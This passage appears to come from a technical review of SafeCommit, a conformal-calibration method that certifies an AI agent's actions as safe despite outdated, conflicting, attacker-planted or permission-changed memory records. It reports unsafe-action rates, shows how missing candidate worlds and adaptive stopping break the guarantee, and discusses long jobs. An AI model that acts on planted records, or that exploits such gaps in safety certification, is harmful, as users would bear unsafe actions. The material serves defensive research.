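These percentages count every episode, including those in which the agent did nothing. Without probes, SafeCommit acted in only 47.2% of episodes, so about 5.3% of the actions it took were unsafe. The guarantee permits this because its 5% limit applies to all episodes. An agent that fell back nine times in ten could meet that limit even if half of its actions were unsafe. To judge how far to trust an action the agent has decided to take, a user needs a limit on the error rate among actions taken. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims for this kind of limit on the answers a model gives when it doesn't decline.

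The next table shows unsafe actions for each kind of memory fault.

| Fault | Best guess | One random check | SafeCommit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated record | 24.1% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Conflicting records | 25.5% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| Record planted by an attacker | 62.5% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Permission that has changed | 51.3% | 4.2% | 3.5% |

Choosing the right probe mattered much more when records conflicted than for the other faults, because a random check could test a world unrelated to the disagreement. Planted records and changed permissions remained the hardest faults because the misleading worlds often scored better than the true one. An agent under attack would encounter mostly planted records, so its error rate could be well above the average for a mixture of faults.

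Here, lowering the target α from 5% to 1% cut unsafe actions to 0.6% and raised the average number of probes only from 0.55 to 0.68. Extra probes take little effort when every answer is short and true, but in an office a probe may mean interrupting a colleague.

The simulator supplied the worlds, their scores and the correct safety labels for these tests, which used no language model or real tools. The results, which Akewar and Ranjan present as a proof of concept, show that the method works when these inputs are correct.

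### Interpretations that nobody proposed

In the main tests, the list of candidate worlds always included the true one. A real agent has to come up with the candidates itself, and if it leaves out the true world, calibration can't add it.

Let β be the chance that the list lacks the true world. If the list does include it, calibration drops it with probability at most α. Adding the two ways of losing it gives

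> P(unsafe action) ≤ β + (1 − β)α ≤ α + β

With α and β both at 5%, the limit is 9.75%, or 10% by the simpler formula.

The folder example has this kind of gap. Two actions give four combinations of safe and unsafe, but the table of worlds contains only three. It leaves out the case where the folder is shared *and* the address is wrong. Suppose both are true and the agent checks the link first. It learns that the folder is shared, which leaves only "folder repurposed". The email is safe in that world, so the system certifies it and the agent writes to the wrong address without looking it up. If the agent looks up the address first, only "address wrong" remains, and it deletes the shared results.

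If the agent ran both probes before acting, they would rule out all three worlds. W would then be empty, and so would U(a) for every action, which means every action would count as certified under the definition. An implementation has to treat an empty W as a sign that the list was wrong.

A plain precondition check would avoid this mistake, because it requires a valid address before the agent sends any email, whatever it has learned about the folder. SafeCommit can also avoid it by listing every combination of the uncertain facts. Each additional fact doubles the number of combinations, but the system can merge combinations in which the same actions are safe. That leaves at most four groups for two actions and eight for three.

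In an appendix, the researchers removed the true world from the list in some episodes.

| True world missing | Unsafe action | Limit (α + β) | Fell back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.0% | 0% |
| 5.0% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 10.1% | 10.1% | 15.1% | 0% |

The limit held, but roughly three quarters of the episodes with a missing world ended in an unsafe action. The agent never fell back, because once the remaining worlds agreed on an action, nothing indicated that they were all false.

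One remedy is to add "something else" to the list. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots that choose their next step with a language model. The model proposes four options and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". Conformal calibration narrows the five options, and the robot asks a person if more than one remains. In SafeCommit, a "something else" world would have to count as unsafe for every action. It would then block each action until a probe confirmed the facts that action depends on, since ruling out the listed alternatives would no longer be enough.

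The size of β in practice is unknown, but the results of Chao and colleagues suggest that it may not be small. In some of their scenarios, a change in one fact undermines another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the outdated fact in only 69% of these, even when asked directly. A model might propose the right world more often than that, because listing a possibility is easier than concluding that it is true.

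The same researchers built a prototype that looks for old notes that new information might affect and marks them as current, outdated or unknown. It does this whenever new information arrives. With the weak model GPT-4o mini, the prototype raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

### Whether the guarantee survives several probes

The proof requires W to contain the true world with probability 1 − α when the agent acts. Ordinary calibration ensures this at one fixed point in each case. But SafeCommit rebuilds W after every probe and acts as soon as the remaining worlds agree, so when the agent stops depends on the sets.

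Habib and Shihab show how this can go wrong. Suppose an agent reassesses its set of possible worlds at three points, and each time the true world scores above the cut-off and is excluded in a different 5% of cases. Each set on its own contains the true world 95% of the time. But if the remaining worlds agree only when the true world is excluded, the agent acts only on the wrong sets, which happens in 15% of cases. With L points and an error rate of α at each, the overall error rate can reach L × α.

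The effect appeared in tests of language classifiers that can stop at an early layer to save time. With a target of 90%, the sets at which the classifiers stopped contained the right answer only 81.4% of the time. The repaired version uses each past case's worst score at any layer and never restores an answer it has excluded. The sets can then only shrink, so wherever the classifier stops, its set contains the final layer's set, which meets the target. The repair raised the figure to 90.1%.

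SafeCommit's simulation avoids the problem because each world has one score for the whole episode and a truthful probe can't remove the true world. If W contains the true world at the start, W still contains it when the agent acts, so the 5% limit applies.

The full design has no such protection. Its suggested score includes disagreement with current tool results, so a misleading result can push the true world above the cut-off partway through. The simplest repair is to freeze the scores before the first probe and let probes remove only worlds they contradict outright. Each probe's chance of wrongly removing the true world then adds to the limit, so two probes with a 1% chance each raise it from 5% to 7%.

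If later evidence can change the scores, the calibration has to cover the whole sequence. *COINS* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for decisions made in stages, such as a medical diagnosis that starts with a routine examination and continues with a biopsy if the result is unclear. All the stages share one error budget, and an extension covers cases where earlier results determine what to examine next.

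*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves that calibration stays valid under adaptive stopping if the stopping rule doesn't depend on the true answer. That result doesn't carry over directly to SafeCommit, which stops when the retained worlds agree. Whether they agree depends on the cut-off, which comes from the true answers in the past cases.

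A correct certificate, like any other check before a tool call, can go out of date before the agent acts. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* that the evidence for an action with lasting effects must still be valid when the agent commits to it.

### Certifying a hundred actions

A 5% limit applies to each decision, so over 100 decisions it allows up to 5 unsafe actions on average. If errors were independent, an agent at the limit would have a 99.4% chance of taking at least one unsafe action, and an agent with the simulation's 2.6% error rate would have a 93% chance.

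To keep the chance of any unsafe action in the whole job below 5%, the designer could divide that 5% among the decisions, allowing each a 0.05% chance. Calibration would then need at least 1,999 past cases. With the 2,000 in the simulation, the cut-off would be the highest score among them, so a single unusual case would determine which worlds the agent keeps.

Akewar and Ranjan acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't extend automatically to long jobs. Besides dividing the budget, they suggest recertifying after every action that changes something. That would catch changes caused by the agent's own actions, but each new certificate would carry its own 5% risk.

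Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks instead, because the steps within a task depend on one another and can't serve as separate cases, while complete tasks can still be exchangeable. They score each past task by the step at which the model was least confident in the correct option. The resulting guarantee covers every step of a new task, provided that people answer the robot's questions correctly.

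For an agent with memory, this would require records of complete jobs in which someone had determined the true state of the world before every action. A 5% limit requires at least 19 such jobs, or 1,900 labeled decisions if each job has 100 actions.
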